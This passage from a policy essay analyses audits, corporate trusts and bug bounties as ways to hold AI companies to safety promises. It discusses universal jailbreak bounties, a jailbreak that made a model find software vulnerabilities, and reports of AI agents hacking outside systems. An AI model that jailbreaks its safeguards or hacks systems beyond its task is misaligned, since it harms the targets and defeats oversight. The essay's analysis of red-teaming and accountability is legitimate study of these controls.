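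| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the pollution board | The plant and the pollution board | A committee of the company's board |
| What can follow a bad report | A fine or closure | A fine or closure | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

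The accord also gives the auditor no right to see any particular material, such as training data, incident logs or the model itself. The company and the auditor settle that between them. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what is intended. If a company decides to screen one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for hacking and does so, the control is operating as intended even if hacking occurs in the sessions it doesn't screen.

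After a bad report, the board committee has to make sure the company fixes the problem. The accord sets no deadline for the repair, and the company does not have to hold back the model in the meantime, publish the report or tell the government. A company could give the audits some legal force by writing them into the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires it to follow, but the accord does not require this.

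Sending the reports to the board addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors who do not run the company day to day. How much that helps depends on how independent those directors are and what they can do.

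A company that expects lawsuits over a rogue agent might want a rigorous audit as proof that it took care. But it might also want a narrow one, because plaintiffs could obtain a damning report and use it in court.

### For and against the accord

Two of the accord's signers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, each called it "a start," while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, celebrated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

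One advantage is that rivals made the same promise at the same time. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because it feared that others would carry on, and a company that hires an auditor now can expect its main competitors to do so too, although Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hiring an auditor is also cheap, so the temptation (*g*) to skip it is small, and bad publicity may be enough to make the companies keep their word. The temptation will be much larger when an auditor finds a serious fault in a nearly finished model, and the accord does little to counter it then.

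Trump argued that the companies have the expertise, and told reporters it was very hard to have outsiders "get into these models" because they are so complex. His argument has some merit. An engineering college can measure the soot from a chimney against a legal limit, whereas evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, and two competent ones might honestly disagree. But a model is easier to recheck than a chimney in one way, because a second evaluator can run the same tests on an identical copy. FAR.AI did manage to compare four companies' models.

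The accord may also help create the outside reviewers that Anthropic found lacking when it wrote its own policy, since six large customers looking for auditors by the end of December should encourage some to form. But auditors learn what their customers want, as they did in Gujarat, where plants had to hire auditors for thirteen years before the experiment and the auditors who served them sold cheap reports with false numbers. Large AI companies will probably hire better-known firms, which have more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor does. That would make false reports less likely, but it would do less to prevent accurate audits with a narrow scope.

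The critics doubt that any voluntary audit can do enough. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The accord has no outside penalty, and it could delay one if it makes Congress feel less urgency. Whether it will is hard to judge so soon, and members of Congress have kept proposing bills since September.

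Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The experiment in Gujarat supports her claim, since the plants that cleaned up most were those with the most to fear from the pollution board.

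Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Independent review resembles the rechecks in Gujarat and would probably help most. Gujarat already had rules on qualifications and limits on how long a firm could keep a client, and 29 percent of the readings were still false. Under such rules, an auditor still wants the same company to hire it again.

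### A self-regulator like the stockbrokers'

The industry has discussed having a standards body test models, which would change who chooses the auditor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body for advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

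FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the firms and punishes violations. The firms fund it, mostly through fees, but none of them chooses its own examiner. This resembles two parts of the Gujarat reform, assigned auditors and a common pool. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, does something like the rechecks by overseeing FINRA and examining brokers itself. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

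Even so, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without catching his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advisory business outside their jurisdiction. A body that tested AI models only before release could likewise miss what companies do with models internally.

An AI version of FINRA would also have far fewer members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can anger any one of them without much risk. If six AI companies split the cost of a standards body equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget, and a company that disliked a ruling could threaten to take its money elsewhere. Government funding or a compulsory fee would remove that threat, but a voluntary body could not require either.

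Other proposals from the same weeks would change different parts of the arrangement. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access," which would determine what auditors may see but not who chooses them. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and no client to please. But they might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or understate them in the hope of the same treatment, and companies would hesitate to show their best models to the people most able to copy them.

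Under any of these plans, a company that failed a test just before a profitable launch would look for the easiest way to avoid the consequences. A broker cannot leave FINRA and keep selling shares to the public, but an AI company could quickly resign from a voluntary standards body and release the model anyway. Only Congress could impose a penalty for leaving like the one that keeps brokers in FINRA.

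## Boards and trusts with power over an AI company's leaders

Under the White House accord, audit reports go to a committee of each company's board, so the accord's value depends partly on what directors can do to the company's leaders. Their strongest power is to dismiss them. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, who are most likely to dismiss a chief executive for losing money. A company that says it puts a public mission first can make this claim more believable by giving the power of dismissal to people with no stake in its profits, so that its leaders risk their jobs if they abandon the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted versions of this idea. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and most of the board's members left within a week.

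### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors in exchange for capped returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. Microsoft committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, but had no seat on the board.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors who did not work at OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The nonprofit's rules allowed the removal, and nobody went to court to overturn it.

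Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new research team, along with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman's removal was reversed in four days, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026). Of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, alongside two new members, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers.

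The staff's threat to leave was easy to believe. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, and it already had the computers and a license to OpenAI's technology. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt a deal that would have let them sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had legal control of an organization whose staff could carry on the same work elsewhere.

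Suppose the directors thought OpenAI would do 100 units of good under a chief executive they trusted and 70 under Altman, and that losing staff would reduce the good it did in proportion. Firing him would then be worthwhile only if fewer than 30 percent of the staff left, but more than 90 percent were threatening to. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That is a plausible view for a nonprofit meant to make AI safe, since closing a harmful company might be an improvement. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff removed that option, because the same people would have done the same work for a company with no nonprofit board above it.

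In the simple test, Altman's posted penalty (*P*) was the loss of his job, and his escape cost (*k*) was low. He agreed to an investigation and returned without his board seat, which he regained the following March.

### The directors' account and the company's

Toner gave the fullest version of the directors' side on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said they acted without warning because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct.

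OpenAI relies on a review that its new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, and it published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. They concluded that the board had the authority to remove him but that his conduct did not require it. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, and had not expected the firing to destabilize the company. Altman has said that he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection.

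The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors cannot judge whether the company is being careful if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, so a breakdown in trust is a safety problem for a board whose main job is oversight. A leader who decides what the board hears also has much control over the chance of detection, *q*.

The criticism of the board's procedure may better explain why it lost. The directors never gave the staff a detailed reason for firing Altman, and employees might have been slower to sign the letter if they had seen the evidence. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court required evidence and a chance to respond to protect the governor from the president. The same steps might have protected OpenAI's directors, though they would also have given Altman time to organize.

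Toner and McCauley later argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Their own experience supports this, but it is a single case, and a board that had won over the senior staff or Microsoft beforehand might have succeeded.

### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's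 own safety thresholds.

The power to halt a release may be more useful than the power to fire. Firing a chief executive is too drastic a response to most faults, and delaying a model is much less likely to make 700 employees threaten to resign. The memorandum also involves an outsider, California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state. The attorney general agreed not to object to the reorganization on the condition that OpenAI make these commitments. If OpenAI tried to strip the foundation of its powers, the state would have a signed document to hold it to.

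But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

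The chief executive or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. If the foundation wanted to replace Altman, it would again have to consider how many employees would leave with him.

### How Anthropic chooses its directors

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with no parent charity. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would eventually choose most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested." They may not directly hold the company's stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust owns one share of Class T stock, which has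 no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, so a majority could decline to reelect a colleague who caused trouble. When Anthropic filed its S-1, four of the five seats were filled. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organization. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members know how institutions work, but none has made a career of studying AI risk, so they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

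The founders have a special share too, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Anthropic created it for the public offering, the first time the company's leaders would have extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors who held preferred stock had previously elected one of those three directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The seven founders vote the share together. If most of them cannot agree, it follows the votes of the public shareholders.

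| Seats on the board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| One "designated" seat | The trust, but employees may get the final say |
| Three | The founders, through their 50.1 percent vote |

The designated seat matters most, because whoever fills it can turn three votes into four. When the trust nominates a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch report. Founders cannot vote in it as employees, but Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally keep an executive off that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects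 most of the board. The trust's power to elect most of the board therefore lets a founder help contest the trust's choices.

If the founders and the employees agree, they can keep the trust from winning a majority. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. The arrangement writes into the company's rules a power that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to resign, and a vote is a much more orderly way to use it. Employees might well side with the trust, since many of them joined Anthropic for its caution, but they also tend to own a lot of its stock.

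The trust has had a majority on the board only briefly so far. Its fourth director, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April 2026, and another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty at the end of October, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the company's charter before the offering. During those five months, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of his sister Daniela and the investors' representative. Nothing suggests that the founders kept the seat empty, and the trust had the right to fill it.

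### Who can end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. 凤凰网 puts the required majority at 85 percent of ordinary shareholders. The trust can also end itself if the board approves, and it has no expiration date.

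The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. If every share counted equally and the founders voted to keep the trust, about 94 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote to abolish it. Outside investors are unlikely to manage this, so the trust is well protected from them. It is less well protected from the founders, because *k* depends on the easiest route. They don't need to abolish the trust if they can win an employee vote over the designated seat.

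The founders' control is easier to end. It lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in the company that holds the special share, and they can choose to give it up ten years after the offering. The directors that the trust does not choose would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to take over those seats. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions even if someone else acquired the trust's share.

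### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they would have to act through advice or through the board. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If their directors would not intervene, the trustees could replace them, perhaps after an employee vote. The new directors would then have to outvote the founders' three directors and order the chief executive to stop, or dismiss him. Anthropic could release the model before all this was done. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release.

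The trustees would have more time in a few situations. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under its safety policy, it also needs the trust's approval for a release that it justifies largely by pointing to rival models.

It is hard to tell how the trustees would use these powers. The accounts of the trust by loops, KSL and 凤凰网 describe its rules in detail, but none mentions a time when it publicly opposed management. Its best opportunity to do so came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The policy called for the board to consult the trust about changes. The trustees may have agreed with this one, or won concessions in private. The trust does not have to publish anything about its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it privately restrains the company or goes along with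 it.

A trust may constrain a company's leaders without ever acting, since leaders who expect resistance will avoid provoking it. But OpenAI's board also looked powerful until it fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him days later, and Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable test.

### Insiders, shareholders and everyone else

The case for giving insiders this much control is that ordinary shareholders would vote to put profit first. At OpenAI, investors with no votes helped reverse the board's decision, and investors with votes would have been even harder to resist. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Its status as a public benefit corporation also helps protect directors from investors who might sue them for giving up too much profit for safety. When the company paused the general release of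 new advanced models eleven days after going public, an impatient fund could sell its shares but could not vote out the chief executive.

This resembles appointing Rogoff's strict central banker, which works only if the person in charge has stricter preferences and keeps them. The special vote shields the founders from other shareholders, but they still have a financial interest in the share price. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a pause that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces each founder's personal share of that loss to about $400 million.

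The founders also worry about competition. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Founders who sincerely believe the mission requires staying ahead could vote to speed up. Insider control protects the mission as the insiders understand it, and others may think that understanding is wrong.

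Those people have few ways to object. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. In a listed company, investors who together own $2 million of stock can bring such a case. That was about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, so going public made the company's promise somewhat easier to enforce. But a court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in 2023 that its terms could also be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Both routes are for investors, although the mission is mostly meant to protect everyone else.

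Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." OpenAI's structure is a gamble too, but California's attorney general can act for the public if the foundation loses the powers it was promised. Anthropic could ask a state for a similar agreement. Investors would still have no control, but someone outside the company would have the right to object if the founders weakened the trust.

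## Bounties paid by the party being tested

If Anthropic's trustees fail to act, people outside the company have few ways to object. A bounty gives outsiders a more direct role. Its sponsor promises to pay anyone who proves it wrong on some point, for instance by finding a flaw in software it considers secure. The payment is a posted penalty (*P*) for being wrong and raises the chance of detection (*q*), because people hoping to collect it will look for flaws. But the sponsor usually writes the terms, judges the claims and keeps the money until it decides to pay.

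### What silence is worth

Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a company's software has a serious flaw. A proper search costs a researcher $8,000 and finds the flaw 60 percent of the time if there is one. The company offers $40,000 for finding the flaw. A researcher who is sure of being paid can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $12,000 from a search, which is more than the search costs.

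If the search finds nothing, outsiders should trust the software more. Out of 100 such companies, 50 would have a flaw, and the searches would find 30 of those. Of the 70 companies with no reported flaw, 20 would still have one. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 29 percent.

If researchers expect the company to pay valid claims only half the time, the expected reward falls to $6,000 and nobody searches. The lack of claims then leaves the chance of a flaw at 50 percent, though the company can still say that nobody has ever claimed its $40,000. Searching is worthwhile only if researchers think the chance of payment is at least two-thirds.

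A sponsor can get the same result in other ways.

| What researchers expect the sponsor to do | Expected reward | Does anyone search? | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every valid claim | $12,000 | Yes | 29% |
| Reject half of valid claims in private | $6,000 | No | 50% |
| Cover only half of the places where a flaw could be | $6,000 | No | 50% |
| Cut the prize to $20,000 after the search | $6,000 | No | 50% |
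| Pay every valid claim but forbid the finder to mention it | $12,000 | Yes | 50% for the public |

In the last row, the company learns about its flaws and can fix them, which is very useful. But the public hears nothing whether or not the researchers succeed, so it learns nothing from the silence.

A larger prize can make up for some of this. If the company covers only half of the places where a flaw could be but offers $80,000, the expected reward returns to $12,000 and people search again. If they report nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 41 percent, because nobody has looked in the other half.

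The sponsor is most tempted to break its promise once the search is over. The researcher has already spent the $8,000, so a company that offers $5,000 for the flaw may well get it. This is time inconsistency again, since the company needed researchers to believe, before they started, that it would pay the full $40,000. Its main reason to pay is the outside loss (*R*), because a cheated researcher may publish the flaw and others will stop searching. This loss matters more to a company that runs bounties every year than to a sponsor offering a single prize.

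### The longitude prize

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west, at sea. To win the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. One approach was to carry a clock set to the time at home and compare it with local noon. The Earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so the clock could be off by no more than two minutes after about six weeks on a rolling ship. Parliament left the judging to a group of admirals, politicians and astronomers, later known as the Board of Longitude.

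John Harrison, a joiner and self-taught clockmaker, worked on the problem for three decades, partly with grants from the board. In the winter of 1761–62 his son took Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, to Jamaica, and it was about five seconds off on arrival. The board asked for another trial, saying that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to be sure of the result and that one good result could be luck. On the way to Barbados in 1764 the watch was off by 39 seconds after 47 days, about a third of the permitted error.

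The commissioners accepted in early 1765 that the watch was accurate enough. But the 1714 act had also required a method to be practicable and useful at sea, and they doubted that a watch only Harrison could make met this condition. Parliament passed a new act that year offering Harrison half the reward for explaining how the watch worked and handing over his timekeepers, and the other half only after more watches of the same kind had proved successful. He gave the explanation and received the first £10,000, less some money the board had already advanced. Nevil Maskelyne, the new Astronomer Royal and therefore a commissioner, tested the watch at Greenwich and reported that it was unreliable. Maskelyne had long favored a rival method based on the position of the moon.

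Harrison appealed to King George III, who had a later watch of his tested at the royal observatory at Kew. In 1773, when Harrison was 80 and nine years had passed since the voyage to Barbados, Parliament granted him £8,750. This brought his total grants to £23,065, more than the prize itself, but the board never declared him the winner. The next year Parliament replaced the offer with a smaller one.

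Parliament had a decent reason for its new conditions. The navy needed many watches, so one that nobody could copy would have been of little use. When the board had another watchmaker copy Harrison's, the work took about two years and cost £450. But Parliament spelled out this requirement only after Harrison had met the one that anybody could measure. If the 1714 act had asked for copies, he could have trained other makers much earlier.

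The published standard still helped Harrison. Because it was a specific number, half a degree, he could show the king and Parliament that he had met it. He eventually got most of the money, even though the sponsor could change the law at any time.

### A company that lost in court

A private sponsor cannot change the law to avoid paying a bounty. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company of London advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed for two weeks. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the inhaler three times a day, caught influenza and claimed the reward. The company refused to pay and argued in court that the advertisement was a mere boast. In 1892 the Court of Appeal ruled that it was a binding offer, and the judges cited the deposit as evidence that the company had meant it.

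The company then doubled its advertised reward to £200, but customers had to apply for the conditions and sign them before starting the treatment, which made the penalty easier to avoid. Carlill won because the original offer was simple enough for a court to tell whether she had met its terms. When a sponsor keeps the right to decide what counts, a court has much less basis for judging whether a claimant has met the terms.

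### What AI companies have offered

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, mostly about biological or chemical weapons.

| Sponsor and date | Top reward | What the winner had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $15,000 | Get answers to ten questions with one technique |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | Be the first to get answers to eight questions with one technique |
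| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Find a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | $25,000 | Be the first to get answers to ten questions with one prompt |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | Be the first to get answers to five questions with one prompt |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | Pass OpenAI's biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak |

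All but the February 2025 contest were open only to people the company had invited or accepted. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of the invitation-only program announced in August 2024. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. If one of them had won the full $15,000, the group would have averaged at most $5 an hour. Many presumably took part for the challenge or the reputation, so real bounties can attract more searching than the pay alone would predict. But the result applies to a prototype that Anthropic could not have sold in that form, because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

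In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack an improved version for a week. It offered no money at first, then announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Raising the reward late does not harm researchers. None of the 339 participants completed a full set of answers in the first five days, but four did in the last two. If the contest had lasted five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that all 339 failed.

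Anthropic had complete control over the verdict and seems to have used it generously. Its own model, Claude, graded the answers and refused to grade about 1 percent of them. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of submissions, and it regraded the entries of two people who had stopped one question short. It then decided that one of the four successful techniques was universal, another was borderline and two did not meet its definition. It owed $30,000 under the published terms but paid $55,000, because it also rewarded two people who had not qualified for either prize. It named the winners and described their approaches in general terms.

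Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 in May and sent detailed instructions only to selected participants. The bounty program ended after a few days, and the company replaced it with an ongoing one when it released Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI has kept its bounties more private. Its July 2025 terms put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a nondisclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2025). The GPT-5 terms that August (OpenAI, 2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used the same wording. All three left smaller awards for partial success to the company's discretion. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private program and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention an outside judge or whether anyone had won an earlier round. A participant wrongly denied an award would have had trouble proving it without breaking the agreement,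 so the absence of public disputes is weak evidence that there were none.

OpenAI handled the change of terms well. It kept GPT-5.5 in the program until July 27, the date it had already announced, and paid the higher reward for that model too. Nobody partway through a search lost the chance to finish it, a protection Harrison did not have in 1765.

Paying only the first finder also limits how many people will search. In the earlier example, if two researchers search at the same time for the $40,000 prize, each can expect $8,400, which barely covers the $8,000 cost of searching. With three, each can expect only $6,240, so the third will not search. If two search and neither finds a flaw, the chance that one exists falls to about 14 percent.

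Rewards also have to rise as safeguards improve. If better safeguards cut a researcher's chance of success from 60 to 30 percent, a $40,000 bounty is worth only $6,000 to the researcher, and it would have to rise to about $53,000 to cover the $8,000 cost of a search. This may be part of why both companies have raised their rewards. OpenAI still pays far more for flaws in its ordinary software, now up to $172,000 for an exceptional find, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

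### Reading the silence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited the lack of public universal jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards worked. It knew of none that could have been found with an ordinary internet search since the previous May, when it launched its upgraded classifiers and bounty. Bounty hunters and outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though more slowly than it had hoped.

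A bounty is part of the reason few jailbreaks appear in public, because it pays people to report them privately. This is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, which was only that effective public jailbreaks were rare, but that rarity doesn't show that few jailbreaks existed. In October the company also measured its own red-teaming goal against bounty entries, so the quality of the entries affected its grade.

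Anthropic acknowledged that the bounty might fail if jailbreaks were worth more to someone else. It looks for black markets and keeps track of how many people are actively searching for jailbreaks. The bounty also makes a black market harder to run, because anyone who buys a jailbreak for less than $25,000 could then claim the reward. A seller would have to find buyers who were willing to pay more or who would never deal with Anthropic. But the bounty has this effect only if criminals also believe that Anthropic pays.

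### Who decides how serious a flaw is

A dispute in June 2026 concerned a jailbreak Amazon researchers had found that let them use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, three days after the model's release, barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

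Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. By Anthropic's account, government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

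If a bounty hunter had reported the same jailbreak, Anthropic's view that it was minor would probably have been final. In this case a second judge disagreed at first, with no published standard to go by, and the company lost almost three weeks of sales of its newest model. An agreed standard could therefore protect the sponsor of a bounty as well as the people who report flaws.

Anthropic has published a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Judges may raise the grade but not lower it, which removes one way for a sponsor to play down a finding.

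A judge can still understate a jailbreak's severity when scoring the four parts of the grade. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the grade is 0 and scoring stops, so the grade depends heavily on which tools the judge chooses for comparison. A technique also gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but if a sponsor ever based payments on the grade, researchers who followed the secrecy rules would reduce their own reward.

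### Escrow, outside judges and published criteria

The most common remedy is to publish the criteria for winning, and both companies have done this in part by stating how many questions a winner must answer. Under their published terms, neither company puts the prize money in escrow or lets an outsider make the final decision. There is no good industry-wide count of these practices, but sponsors elsewhere sometimes give up more control. Immunefi, a platform for bounties on cryptocurrency software, lets sponsors lock prize money in a vault that anyone can inspect.

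Escrow would do little here. OpenAI takes in $50,000 in less than a minute, so it can clearly pay. The easiest way to avoid paying is to reject the claim, and escrow doesn't help the researcher if the sponsor still decides when to release the money. Escrow would be more useful for a start-up that might run out of cash.

The rules Anthropic posted in May 2026 for its ordinary security bounty show how much the company being tested can decide. They exclude jailbreaks, which researchers may report by email. Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and researchers may not disclose one until the company confirms in writing that they can, with no deadline for doing so. Researchers also may not demand payment as a condition of reporting a flaw, so they have to give up their only leverage first.

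Anthropic can change the rules at any time, but it judges each report under the rules in force when the report arrived. A rule change can therefore still hurt someone who has spent months searching for a flaw and is about to report it.

An outside judge would address the problem more directly. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the company was offering $300,000 for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Gray Swan does not make those models, so a successful attack does not embarrass it. But it has tested prototype safeguards for Anthropic, and a judge that hopes for more work from those companies may be lenient with them, as the auditors in Gujarat were.

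### Why an honest sponsor may want discretion

False claims take little effort to make, and with AI they take even less. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in early 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless AI-written reports. Under its rules, Anthropic can close theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration of every flaw.

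Suppose a sponsor has to send every rejected claim to an outside judge, who wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad ones. A false claim for $40,000 is then worth $400 on average and might cost $50 to produce. People would send thousands, and the sponsor would have to pay for both the judging and the mistakes. Discretion over which claims go to the judge lets the sponsor discard the obviously bad ones.

Other claims are true but too dangerous to share. A working universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help a murderer, and each additional judge who sees it might leak it. The list of test questions may also be sensitive. These are good reasons to vet entrants and keep techniques secret, but not to hide how many claims a company received, how many it rejected or how much it paid. Anthropic disclosed the number of successful entrants and the total it paid after its public contest in 2025, and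 OpenAI could do the same without revealing any prompts. Disputed claims could go to government testers, who already handle dangerous material and have tested Anthropic's safeguards.

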